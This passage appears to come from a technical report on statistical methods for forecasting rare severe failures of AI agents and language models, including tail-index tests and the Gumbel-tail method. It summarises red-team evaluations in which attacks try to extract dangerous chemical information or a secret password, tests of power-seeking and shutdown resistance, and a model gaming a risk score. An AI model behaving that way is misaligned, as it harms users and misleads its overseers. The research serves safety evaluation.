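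A hidden mixture can also make risk appear to fall during a task when it is constant. Suppose an agent's *hazard*, its chance of failing in the next minute if it hasn't failed yet, is always 1% on half of all tasks and 10% on the other half. The overall hazard starts at 5.5% and falls to about 1.5% after 30 minutes, because most of the risky tasks have already failed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses analyses in which the hazard appears to fall as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from such data that hazards really do decline, but researchers can distinguish a real decline from a mixture only by running the same tasks repeatedly.

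*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with hazards that rise during long decision-making tasks. Both results may be right for their own tasks. Mixing cases that each have a constant hazard can make the overall hazard fall but can't make it rise. A rising hazard is therefore harder to attribute to unrecorded differences between cases, provided the later steps aren't more difficult.

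### Crossing a threshold

Some conditions do no harm until they pass a limit. In another invented example, reviewers can check 100 agent actions an hour, and any further actions go through unchecked. The number of actions per hour is roughly normal, with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, so it exceeds 100 for about 0.3 hours a year. If the average rises by only 3%, to 82.5, it exceeds 100 for about two hours a year. The increase is sevenfold, as in the first mechanism, but here the shift is in the workload, so the average loss may not change beforehand.

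*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a general model of this kind. A control parameter α, such as the amount of computing power or the intensity of an attack, fluctuates at random. Below a critical value α_c, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above α_c, the system jumps to a new state, and the loss depends on how far that state is from the safe one. If every crossing causes a severe failure, the chance of a severe failure equals the chance that α exceeds α_c.

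Perrier also argues that the losses will have a heavy tail, but the argument is inconsistent. The theorem equates the chance of a loss above y with the chance that α exceeds α_c + η(y), and assumes that the margin η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. Taken literally, this would make an infinite loss possible every time α crosses the threshold. In Perrier's main example, a standard tipping point called a *fold*, the distance to the new state grows with the square root of α − α_c. Losses just past the threshold are close to zero, and larger losses require α to go further, so η(y) grows with y. If α is normally distributed and the loss is proportional to the distance to the new state, the losses have an even thinner tail than a normal distribution.

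A power-law tail can arise in two ways. α itself may have a heavy tail, which makes the losses heavy-tailed too. Or losses may grow as α gets closer to the threshold, for instance if the loss is 1/(α − α_c)^r. A loss above y then requires α to be within y^(−1/r) of the threshold. If α has a smooth distribution there, the probability of this is roughly proportional to y^(−1/r), which gives ξ = r. It's hard to think of a realistic failure in which barely crossing a limit is worse than far exceeding it.

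Perrier's paper contains no data from AI systems, so it offers a hypothesis to test. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after they had begun to exchange messages, but a single incident can't distinguish a threshold from a gradual increase. Better evidence for a threshold would be a gap between small and large losses, with nearly all the large losses occurring when some recorded quantity, such as the number of agents or the length of the review queue, was above the same value.

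## Testing whether the tail depends on the state

Long tasks can produce more severe failures because they fail more often, because all their failures do more damage, or because their losses have a heavier tail. An analyst can test these explanations in that order, starting with simple counts. Of the three, a heavier tail matters most for forecasts. Yang (2026), in *Testing Tail-Index Homogeneity via Exceedance-Covariate Independence*, notes that assuming too thin a tail for a high-risk group can severely understate its extreme losses, and that the error grows as the analyst extrapolates further.

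### Comparing the states directly

The table shows an average month of the invented agent service. Long tasks have σ = 3 hours and ξ = 0.5, as before. Short tasks have σ = 1 hour and ξ = 0.1.

| Invented example, per month | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures | 950 (0.1%) | 200 (0.4%) |
| Average loss per failure | 1.1 hours | 6 hours |
| Failures over 10 hours | 0.9 | 28 |
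| Failures over 100 hours | about 0 | 0.64 |

Long tasks fail four times as often as short ones (95% range 3.4 to 4.7), so chance can't explain the difference. The mean excess gives an early indication of the tail's shape. When the threshold rises by an hour, the mean excess rises by an hour on long tasks but by only about seven minutes on short ones.

Even a few severe failures can be informative. Suppose that after three months two failures have exceeded 100 hours, both on long tasks. Long tasks make up 5% of use, so if every task were equally likely to end in a severe failure, both would be on long tasks only 0.25% of the time. Part of the explanation is that long tasks fail more often. They account for 17% of all failures, so if severity didn't depend on task length, both severe failures would be on long tasks about 3% of the time. This is some evidence that failures on long tasks are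 worse, but two events are too few to tell whether the difference is in the scale or the shape of the tail.

### Rescaling the losses

If only the scale depends on the state, dividing each loss by its state's average makes the distributions identical. With a threshold of zero, the average is σ/(1 − ξ), so the chance that a loss is more than y times the average is

*(1 + ξy/(1 − ξ))^(−1/ξ)*

This formula doesn't contain σ, so any remaining difference comes from the shape. In the invented service, 0.83% of failures on long tasks and 0.06% of those on short tasks exceed ten times their state's average. In a month, however, the company would see only one or two such failures on long tasks and probably at most one on short tasks, so it needs a test that uses all the losses.

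One option is a *permutation test*. The analyst measures the largest gap between the two rescaled distributions, then shuffles the rescaled losses between the states a thousand times, rescaling each shuffled group again. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the original, the shapes probably differ. When the tail is as heavy as it is for long tasks, dividing by the median is safer than dividing by the average, because a single huge loss can double a state's average and make all its other losses look small.

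This comparison covers mild failures as well as severe ones, so it can detect differences that have nothing to do with the tail. Yang's test uses only losses above a high threshold w. Suppose the chance of a loss above y in state s is κₛ × y^(−1/ξₛ), where κₛ measures how common large losses are. Among losses above w, the chance that a loss is more than r times w is then

*κₛ(rw)^(−1/ξₛ) ÷ κₛw^(−1/ξₛ) = r^(−1/ξₛ)*

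If the tail has the same shape in every state, the ratio of loss to threshold has the same distribution in every state, because κₛ cancels. This holds even if large losses are much more common in some states than in others. Yang measures the association between the logarithm of this ratio and the state using distance covariance, a statistic that is zero only when two quantities are independent. Shuffling then shows how much association would arise by chance.

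Yang applied the test to 24,944 French motor insurance claims. The amount that only 5% of claims exceed rose by about 6% for each standard deviation by which a driver's claims record was worse. But neither Yang's test nor three alternatives found a difference in the tail shape ξ, which was about 0.8 overall. A worse record therefore seems to make large claims larger without making the tail heavier, although the tests could have missed a small difference in shape. Splitting the 1,247 largest claims into two equal groups would give 80% power to detect a difference in ξ of about 0.13, under the standard error formula for the Hill estimator.

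### Letting the scale and shape vary

The analyst can also fit generalized Pareto models in which σ and ξ depend on the state, starting with the simplest.

| Model | Scale σ | Shape ξ | Parameters with two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tail everywhere | Common | Common | 2 |
| Rescaled tail | Differs by state | Common | 3 |
| Different tails | Differs by state | Differs by state | 4 |

For a state variable with many values, such as the planned length L of a task, the richest model could be

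*ln σ = a + b × ln L and ξ = c + d × ln L*

The logarithm keeps σ positive. If b is 0.5, tasks four times as long have twice the scale. The rescaled-tail model sets d to zero, and the simplest model sets both b and d to zero.

To compare two of these models, the analyst doubles the difference between their maximum log-likelihoods. If the simpler model is correct and there are enough failures, this *likelihood ratio statistic* exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time when the richer model has one more parameter, and 5.99 only 5% of the time when it has two more. These limits are unreliable with only a few dozen exceedances, so the analyst should instead simulate data from the simpler model to find out how large the statistic gets by chance.

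The analyst has to let the scale vary between states before letting the shape vary. If two states with different scales share one σ in the model, their fitted shapes can differ to compensate.

### How many failures the test needs

The power of the test depends on the standard error of ξ, which is about (1 + ξ)/√n. After one month, the invented company has 950 failures on short tasks and 200 on long ones. If it uses all of them, with a threshold of zero, the standard errors are 1.1/√950 = 0.036 and 1.5/√200 = 0.106. The expected difference between the two estimates, divided by its standard error, is

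*z = (0.5 − 0.1) / √(0.036² + 0.106²) = 0.4 / 0.112 = 3.6*

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if z is above 1.96. z varies by chance by about 1 in either direction, so the company has a 95% chance of detecting the difference. After one week it has about a quarter as many failures, roughly 240 and 50, so the expected z is 1.8 and the company would miss the difference more often than not.

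The scale is much easier to compare. The standard error of ln σ is about √(2(1 + ξ)/n), so the threefold difference in scale gives an expected z of about 8 after a month and 4 after a week. A company could therefore establish within days that failures on long tasks are larger, but still not know whether their tail is heavier.

Smaller differences in shape require many more failures. For 80% power, the expected z has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8, because a normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean. With n exceedances in each state, this gives

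*n = 2.8² × ((1 + ξ₁)² + (1 + ξ₂)²) / (ξ₁ − ξ₂)²*

To distinguish ξ = 0.2 from ξ = 0.5, the company needs 7.84 × (1.44 + 2.25)/0.09, or about 320 exceedances in each state. If it can use every failure, it collects that many on long tasks in seven weeks. If the generalized Pareto distribution fits only above 10 hours, the company collects 28 exceedances a month and needs almost a year.

Raising the threshold also weakens the original comparison. If the company uses only the largest 14% of losses in each state, the expected z after a month falls from 3.6 to 1.3. Failures that happen together reduce it further.

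The Hill estimator has a smaller standard error, so it seems to need only about 25 exceedances in each state instead of 320. *A moving window approach for nonparametric estimation of the conditional tail index* (Gardes and Girard, 2011) gives the same error formula, ξ/√k, for a version with state variables. But at low thresholds, the estimator's bias can create a false difference between states.

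### A separate threshold for each state

Using a common threshold can make two tails with the same shape look different. Suppose two states each have 200 failures and a ξ of 0.5, but σ is 3 hours in one and 12 hours in the other. At a common threshold of 10 hours, the Hill estimate averages 0.68 in the first state and 1.04 in the second. The estimates differ because 10 hours is further into the tail in the first state, where 14% of losses exceed it, than in the second, where half do. The expected z for the difference is about 2.6, so an analyst would probably report, wrongly, that the shape depends on the state.

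Using the same proportion of losses from each state removes the false difference. With the largest 14% of losses in each state, the thresholds are 10 and 40 hours, and the Hill estimate averages 0.68 in both states, which is still too high but equally so. When the state variable has many values, *Single-index models for extreme value index regression* (Yoshida, 2022) sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of the losses expected in each state, so the threshold varies with the state.

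Another remedy is to shift the data. Adding σ/ξ to every loss turns a generalized Pareto distribution into an exact power law, so adding 6 hours in the first state and 24 in the second would remove the bias. In practice, the analyst has to estimate or guess the shift. *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) uses shifts of this kind before comparing two tail shapes.

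Using the same threshold for every state can also hide a real difference between them. With a threshold of 10 hours, the invented company would have about 28 exceedances a month on long tasks and one on short tasks, so it would have almost no short-task data to compare. Yang proves that this problem gets worse as the threshold rises, because exceedances come increasingly from the states with the heaviest tails.

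Yang's solution is to divide the failures into two groups that probably have different tails and take the largest losses from each. The test uses a fifth of the data to find the groups, by predicting which losses above one threshold also exceed a higher one. It then compares the groups using the rest of the data. In simulations where only the scale varied, this version wrongly found a difference about 5% of the time, as intended. The version with a common threshold did so slightly more often than intended in one setting. When two variables affected the shape only in combination, the version with separate groups became the most powerful of the four tests as the effect grew.

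State-specific thresholds fix in advance the share of losses above them, so the fitted tails no longer show that long tasks produce more large losses. To forecast severe failures, the company has to combine each state's tail with that state's threshold and the number of failures above it.

### Methods for states with many values

Sorting tasks into short and long discards information if planned length ranges from a minute to a day. *Tail index regression* uses the actual length and usually assumes that

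*ln(1/ξ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …*

where the x's are state variables. A negative coefficient means that the tail gets heavier as the variable increases. Nicolau and Rodrigues (2024), in *A simple but powerful tail index regression*, show how to estimate the coefficients with ordinary least squares. If Y follows a power law above the threshold w, then ln(Y/w) equals ξ times a random number with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1. Taking logarithms again gives

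*−ln ln(Y/w) = ln(1/ξ) + noise*

The noise has mean 0.577 and variance π²/6 in every state. The analyst can subtract 0.577 from the left side and regress the result on the state variables in any spreadsheet.

Least squares is simpler than maximum likelihood but less precise. With an exact power law, its estimates have about 1.6 times the variance, so it needs about 1.6 times as many exceedances to be as precise. Losses barely above the threshold also have a lot of influence. A loss 0.1% above the threshold gives a value of 6.9 on the left side of the equation, while a loss a hundred times the threshold gives −1.5. The calculation fails if a loss equals the threshold, which can happen when staff round repair times to whole hours.

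Regression can miss a pattern that isn't a straight line, such as a tail that becomes heavier only beyond four hours. The moving window approach of Gardes and Girard avoids this by estimating ξ separately around each point, for example from tasks planned to take between three and five hours. It assumes little about the pattern, but each estimate uses only a few failures. With more state variables, the number of usable failures shrinks quickly, because few failures are similar in all of them. If the tail shape changes gradually, the convergence rate that Gardes and Girard derive implies that halving the error takes about 8 times as many failures with one variable and 64 times as many with four.

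Yoshida's *single-index model* combines all the state variables into one weighted score and estimates a smooth curve for ξ along that score. The curve can bend, yet the analyst needs only enough data to estimate it and the weights. However, the model can't represent two variables that affect the tail in unrelated ways. The *varying coefficient model* is more flexible because one variable can change the effect of another. For instance, permission to delete files might make little difference on short tasks but a large one on long tasks. The analyst can use the tests in *Hypothesis testing for varying coefficient models in tail index regression* (Momoki and Yoshida, 2022) to check whether such an effect is constant or zero, and so whether a simpler model is enough.

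All these methods try to estimate how the shape changes, which is the hardest part. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes*, deliberately keep the shape constant. In their model, for a high enough limit y,

*chance of a loss above y in state x = c(x) × overall chance of a loss above y*

where c(x) depends on a weighted sum of the state variables. If c is 3, losses above any high limit are three times as common in that state as overall, at 100 hours and at 1,000 hours alike. With a ξ of 0.5, this is equivalent to making every large loss √3, or about 1.7, times as large.

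The model can handle many variables even when there are very few extreme losses. Chen and Zhou applied it to 8,423 car insurance records with 43 variables, using only the 50 largest claims in each fit. Expensive cars raised the chance of a very large claim, while minivans, city addresses and managerial jobs lowered it. The model's error in predicting the largest 2% of claims was about 5% lower than without any variables. A standard logistic regression reduced the error by less than 1%.

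Chen and Zhou acknowledge that their model has no formal test yet. They suggest testing whether the tail shape is constant, and Yang's method does this. Their model would be wrong for the invented service, because the ratio of severe failures on long tasks to those on short tasks keeps growing as the limit rises. An analyst who measured c at 10 hours would underestimate how dangerous long tasks are at 100 hours.

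### Testing many variables at once

A log may contain 20 state variables, such as the model version and the customer's time zone. If none of them affects the tail, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then requires a z above 3.02, and distinguishing ξ = 0.2 from ξ = 0.5 with 80% power takes about 610 exceedances in each state instead of 320.

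Screening reduces the number of tests. Yoshida and Umezu (2024), in *Sure independence screening for covariate-dependent extreme value index estimation*, estimate the tail shape at several values of each variable and rank the variables by how much these estimates differ from the overall shape. In one simulated dataset with 2,500 observations and 25 variables, a narrow window gave an irrelevant variable a higher score than one that affected the tail. A window covering the whole range gave the relevant variable a score 17 times higher. Yoshida and Umezu recommend screening only as a first stage. The company should test the remaining variables on failures from a different month, because it will overestimate their effects if it reuses the failures it screened on.

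Testing variables one at a time can still mislead. Suppose 5% of long tasks have permission to delete files and a ξ of 0.5, while all other tasks have a ξ of 0.1. Far enough into the tail, nearly all losses on long tasks come from that 5%, so long tasks as a group have a ξ of 0.5 even though length itself has no effect. The analyst needs to test length and permissions together.

### States that people choose

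Customers and engineers usually choose the operating state, and their reasons may also affect the losses. For example, a company may give its hardest tasks to its most capable model. In an invented case, two models each handle a million tasks, and the newer model's rate of severe failures is half the older one's on both easy and hard tasks. Because the newer model handles most of the hard tasks, it could still have more severe failures overall.

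| Severe failures per million tasks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Hard tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Share of hard tasks | 10% | 80% |
| All tasks, as assigned | 3.8 | 8.2 |
| All tasks, with the same mix (45% hard) | 10.1 | 5.05 |

On the tasks each was assigned, the newer model seems more than twice as dangerous as the older one. Comparing them on tasks of the same difficulty, or applying both models' failure rates to the same mix of difficulties, gives the correct result. But someone has to judge the difficulty before each task starts, as with any other state variable.

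An analyst can also weight each failure by one divided by the chance that its task would go to the model that handled it. This is risky when failures are rare, because a single accident can determine the result. The older model receives one in nine of the hard tasks, so each of its failures on them counts nine times. If it received no hard tasks, weighting could not be used to estimate how it would perform on them.

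Random assignment solves the problem even when nobody has recorded the difficulty. The company could send 5% of tasks to a randomly chosen model and compare losses within that group. Severe failures would be too rare there to compare directly, so it would have to compare milder failures and fitted tails. Permissions are harder to randomize because customers usually choose them for a reason. Without random assignment, a heavier tail in one state still helps predict losses under current use, but it doesn't prove that changing the state would reduce them.

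### When there are too few failures

When there are too few failures to estimate a shape in each state, analysts often assume a common shape ξ and let only the scale σ vary. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) distinguishes this from the stronger assumption that extreme quantiles are equal across states. Pooling the shape requires only that these quantiles be proportional, so the 99.9th percentile of losses on long tasks could be five times that on short tasks.

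A non-significant test is not enough to support the assumption. After one week, the invented company has about 50 failures on long tasks and 240 on short ones, and it would probably find no significant difference in shape. The pooled estimate of ξ would be about 0.14, close to the value for short tasks because they supply most of the data. If the average loss on long tasks stays at 6 hours, that estimate implies about a 0.009% chance that a long-task failure loses more than 100 hours. The true chance is 0.32%, nearly 40 times higher. *High dimensional inference for extreme value indices* (2024) reports that applied studies have assumed equal shapes across large numbers of variables without a rigorous test.

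Using only the 50 failures on long tasks avoids this error but gives a very wide 95% range for ξ, from 0.08 to 0.92. If σ(1 + ξ) stays at 4.5 hours, the chance that a failure exceeds 100 hours could be from about 1 in 650,000 to about 1 in 55. The company should report this range alongside the pooled estimate and the 95% range for the difference in shape, which is −0.04 to 0.84. That range includes zero but also differences large enough to make long tasks far more dangerous.

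Pooling is safer among states that are likely to fail in the same way, such as long tasks for two customers with the same permissions and backups. The company could also pool partially, by moving each state's estimate towards the common value, and further when the state has few failures. How far to move them depends on how much the tail's true shape varies between states. The company can't estimate this from only two states, so until it has more failures on long tasks, it can calculate the result for several plausible amounts of variation and plan for the worse results.

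## Forecasting from a small evaluation to full deployment

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. If none of the thousand produces a severe failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows 3 million failures in a billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how to get more information from such a test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure.

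### How the method works

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. A query's *elicitation probability*, p, is the chance that one sampled answer contains a specified bad behaviour. Suppose p is 1 in 100 for one query and 1 in a billion for another, but both get harmless answers in a pass-or-fail test. The test records a pass for both, although the first would probably cause a failure within a few hundred repetitions.

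A tester can estimate p by sampling many answers to the same query, but 100 answers can't distinguish a p of 1 in 10,000 from zero. For an exact piece of text, the tester can calculate p in one pass, however small it is, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of one). But this leaves out every other wording of the same harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) bases similar forecasts on importance sampling ("Sampling methods that reach failures too rare to observe").

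The forecast takes five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries like those expected in deployment and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is −2.63 when p is one in a million and 0.37 when p is 50%.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note the *survival* of each, which is the share of queries that score at least as high. In a sample of 1,000, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
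4. Fit a straight line, log(survival) = a × score + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to a survival of 1/n, where n is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score there back to a probability.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries reduces −log p from 13.8 to 9.2, which multiplies it by 2/3. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase multiplies −log p by 2/3 again.

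| Invented example: one query in | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The same line gives the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets a single answer. If the line holds however far it is extended, the average p over all queries is about 1.32 in a million. The chance of at least one bad answer is then 0.13% in a test of 1,000 queries, 12% in a deployment of 100,000 and 73% in a deployment of a million. A deployment's risk can therefore be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure.

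The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* pattern, so they call this the Gumbel-tail method. This corresponds to scores with an exponential tail, or ξ = 0 in "Estimating a tail from few severe failures". They expect this pattern partly by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more computing power. Searching through more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so the worst p might grow just as predictably. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only tests can show whether it works.

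### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first forecast how likely models were to give away information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries to extract the information. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them as the evaluation and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment, so they could compare each forecast with the actual worst query. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, the version before it was trained as an assistant.

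The paper's forecasts of the worst query's p were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across the tested settings, and 86% of the time when forecasting 90,000 queries from 900. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives only the 86% figure. The 72% figure is lower because it includes harder forecasts, some from only 100 queries. The average error reached 2.3 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries, but was 1.2 when forecasting 90,000 queries from 1,000.

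The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute errors were below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny.

Jones and colleagues compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The methods differed more when forecasting how many queries have a p above a high limit, such as 50%, that no query in the evaluation exceeded. The average error was then 0.8 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail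 method and 3.7 for the baseline.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each query and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere. When the highest p was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in the deployment, the forecast was also above 50% three times out of four.

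Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary use rather than attacks. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the worst p were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline, but the two methods did about equally well on combined results for groups of ten questions. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

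The method uses only ten scores, half the minimum that Belzile and Davison suggest for fitting a tail, so one unusual query can change the forecast considerably. The forecasts also have no margins of error. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluations, while a real deployment could be a million times larger.

The method also assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A developer can come closer to meeting this assumption by running a small trial release or replaying recorded conversations ("Testing across operating states before release"). But attackers change their queries when the old ones fail, and users find new uses for a more capable model. Jones and colleagues didn't test how accurate their forecasts remain after such changes.

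### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error of a Gumbel-tail forecast into three main parts:

*forecast score − actual worst score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term*

The *rank term* arises because the method treats the worst of 1,000 queries as exactly a 1-in-1,000 query. It could easily be a 1-in-500 or a 1-in-5,000 query, and its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,800. The tenth-worst query averages about 1 in 105 on the same scale, much closer to its assumed 1 in 100. The top end of the line is therefore too high on average, and extending the line increases the error.

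With ten scores, the forecast for a deployment 100 times larger than the evaluation is too high on average, by about two thirds of the rise the line predicts for a tenfold increase in queries. In the invented example, an error of this size would turn a p of 1.7% into a forecast of 4.4%. This bias may explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. A different rule for assigning ranks can remove the bias, but not the random error.

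The *curvature term* is the error from extending a straight line when the real tail bends. Suppose that beyond the worst 1 in 1,000 queries in the invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by 0.8 instead of 2/3. The worst query in 100,000 then has a p of 0.3%, so the forecast of 1.7% is too high. If the multiplier is 0.5, the worst query has a p of 10% and the forecast is too low. An evaluation of 1,000 queries contains too few of these rare queries for us to tell which way the tail bends.

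The *occupancy term* appears when the evaluation misses a rare group of high-risk queries. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 comes from an operating state in which the model fails half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these queries (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. If the evaluation misses them, the forecast failure probability for the worst query would still be 1.7%, although the true probability is 50%. The developer would expect 0.13 failures in deployment and get about five.

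Even if the evaluation includes one of these queries, the forecast isn't much better. In the invented example, a single query with a p of 50% among the top ten changes the line's slope enough to raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to over 99%.

Forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a deployment only eight times larger than the evaluation.

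Jones and colleagues found mostly overestimates. Their queries about each substance came from a single template, so they were probably more alike than real users' prompts and less likely to include a rare, dangerous group. The two papers also measured different behaviours, so this explanation is uncertain.

Forecasts can also be wrong because the evaluation and deployment queries come from different distributions. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough out in the tail. A developer who checks that test queries resemble real ones overall therefore learns little about the rarest ones. In one of their experiments, using only the mildest kind of attack in the evaluation raised the typical forecast error from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude.

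### Training models to have predictable tails

If a model's scores on common queries are poor predictors of its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small evaluation and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In their main method, a query's score can influence the adjustment only in the direction that would lower that query's risk.

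They tested this *forecastability training* in two settings:

- In a password game, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B had instructions never to reveal a secret password. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks. An evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.
- In a gridworld, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The evaluation had 96 layouts and the deployment 1,920.

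The table compares the results with those of training that only reduced risk or improved the agent's performance. *Calibration* corrects the forecast based on its errors in the training data.

| Factor by which the squared forecast error fell | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | under 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary training | under 6 | 15 |
| Ordinary training and calibration | under 6 | 26 |
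| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

However, a model with a predictable tail can still be unsafe. For example, a model that always reveals the password is perfectly predictable. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model without the restriction on risk and with a fixed split between evaluation and deployment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the restriction, that probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, as it did with ordinary training.

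The restriction doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model can get a lower risk score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. Before training, 388 replies revealed the password, 170 of them only after the first token. After training, none revealed it. In their first runs on toxic WildChat prompts, though, both forecastability training and ordinary training ruined the models' replies.

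Much of the improvement in the password game also seems to come from making all the probabilities lower and more alike, which shrinks any forecast error. When the results from a harder version of the game were corrected for this, the main method's forecasts were worse than those for the untrained model. A gentler method, which limits how far the scores can move, reduced the squared error by a factor of only 4.4, but most of that gain remained after the correction. Schwarzer and Niekum say that the corrected values depend on the correction used.

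Forecastability training also requires a large set of scored queries, and the model can learn from the rare group only if the set includes it. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who needs many forecasts from small evaluations of similar tasks. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the results hold for frontier models.

### Forecasting each state separately

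Mixing operating states in one evaluation makes curvature and occupancy errors more likely. If the worst scores rise faster on long tasks than on short ones, long tasks make up a growing share of the worst cases as use increases. The combined tail then bends upwards, possibly beyond the range of the evaluation. A rare state may not appear in the evaluation.

A developer can reduce both problems by evaluating each state separately, fitting a line to each, and combining the forecasts according to the expected state mix. The sum is the same as in "Rare severe failures and the states in which they happen", except that each state's average p replaces its failure rate and its share of severe failures. The average p has to include the forecast part of the tail, since rare queries may contribute most of the average. Suppose the failure in the invented agent service is deleting a customer's database.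 Long tasks have the same tail as in the earlier example, with an average p of 1.32 in a million, and the average for short tasks is a hundred times lower.

| Invented example: expected deletions per year | Long tasks at 5% of use | Long tasks at 20% of use |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Long tasks | 0.79 | 3.2 |
| All tasks | 0.94 | 3.3 |

The company can update this forecast without new tests when the state mix changes, as long as behaviour within each state stays the same. To forecast the worst task, it reads each state's line at the number of tasks expected in that state and takes the highest result. If long tasks grow from 50,000 to 200,000 a month, the p of the worst one in a month rises from about 1.0% to 2.7%.

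Testers usually have to create rare states deliberately, because they would need about 10 million ordinary queries to collect 1,000 from a state that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 queries. Measuring p is much harder for agents than for single answers. An agent can delete a database through many different sequences of actions, so the probability of one exact text is of little use. Running a five-hour task hundreds of times is also expensive.

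### States that nobody sampled

Extrapolation can't account for a state that is missing from the evaluation. Suppose two agents behave identically on every task without permission to delete files. With that permission, one never deletes the wrong files and the other does so on 1 task in 10. An evaluation without the permission produces the same data for both agents, however many tasks it includes, so any formula gives the same forecast for both, and that forecast must be wrong for at least one.

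The developer can still limit the number of possible failures by limiting how often the agent runs in the new state. If the agent has permission to delete files in only 0.1% of the invented service's million monthly tasks, at most 1,000 tasks a month can go wrong because of that permission. That limit is very loose, but it requires no knowledge of how the agent behaves. To justify a lower figure, the developer has to test the agent with the permission or assume that it behaves as it does in some other state. The same applies to a new model version, even if the previous version's forecasts were accurate.

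## Sampling methods that reach failures too rare to observe

A tester who estimates a failure rate p from n independent runs should expect a relative error of about

*relative error = 1/√(n × p)*

To reduce the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate to 10%, the tester has to see about 100 failures. At a rate of one in a million, that takes 100 million runs, or more than eight years of use for the hypothetical agent service. A million runs have a 37% chance of producing no failures. Testers need far fewer runs if they make failures more common during the test and then mathematically correct the estimated rate.

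### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws answers from a different source, usually a version of the model that fails more often, and gives each failure a weight. If P(x) is the chance that the tested model gives the answer x, and Q(x) is the chance that the sampling model gives it, the weight is P(x)/Q(x). For n sampled answers,

*estimated failure rate = (sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the failures) / n*

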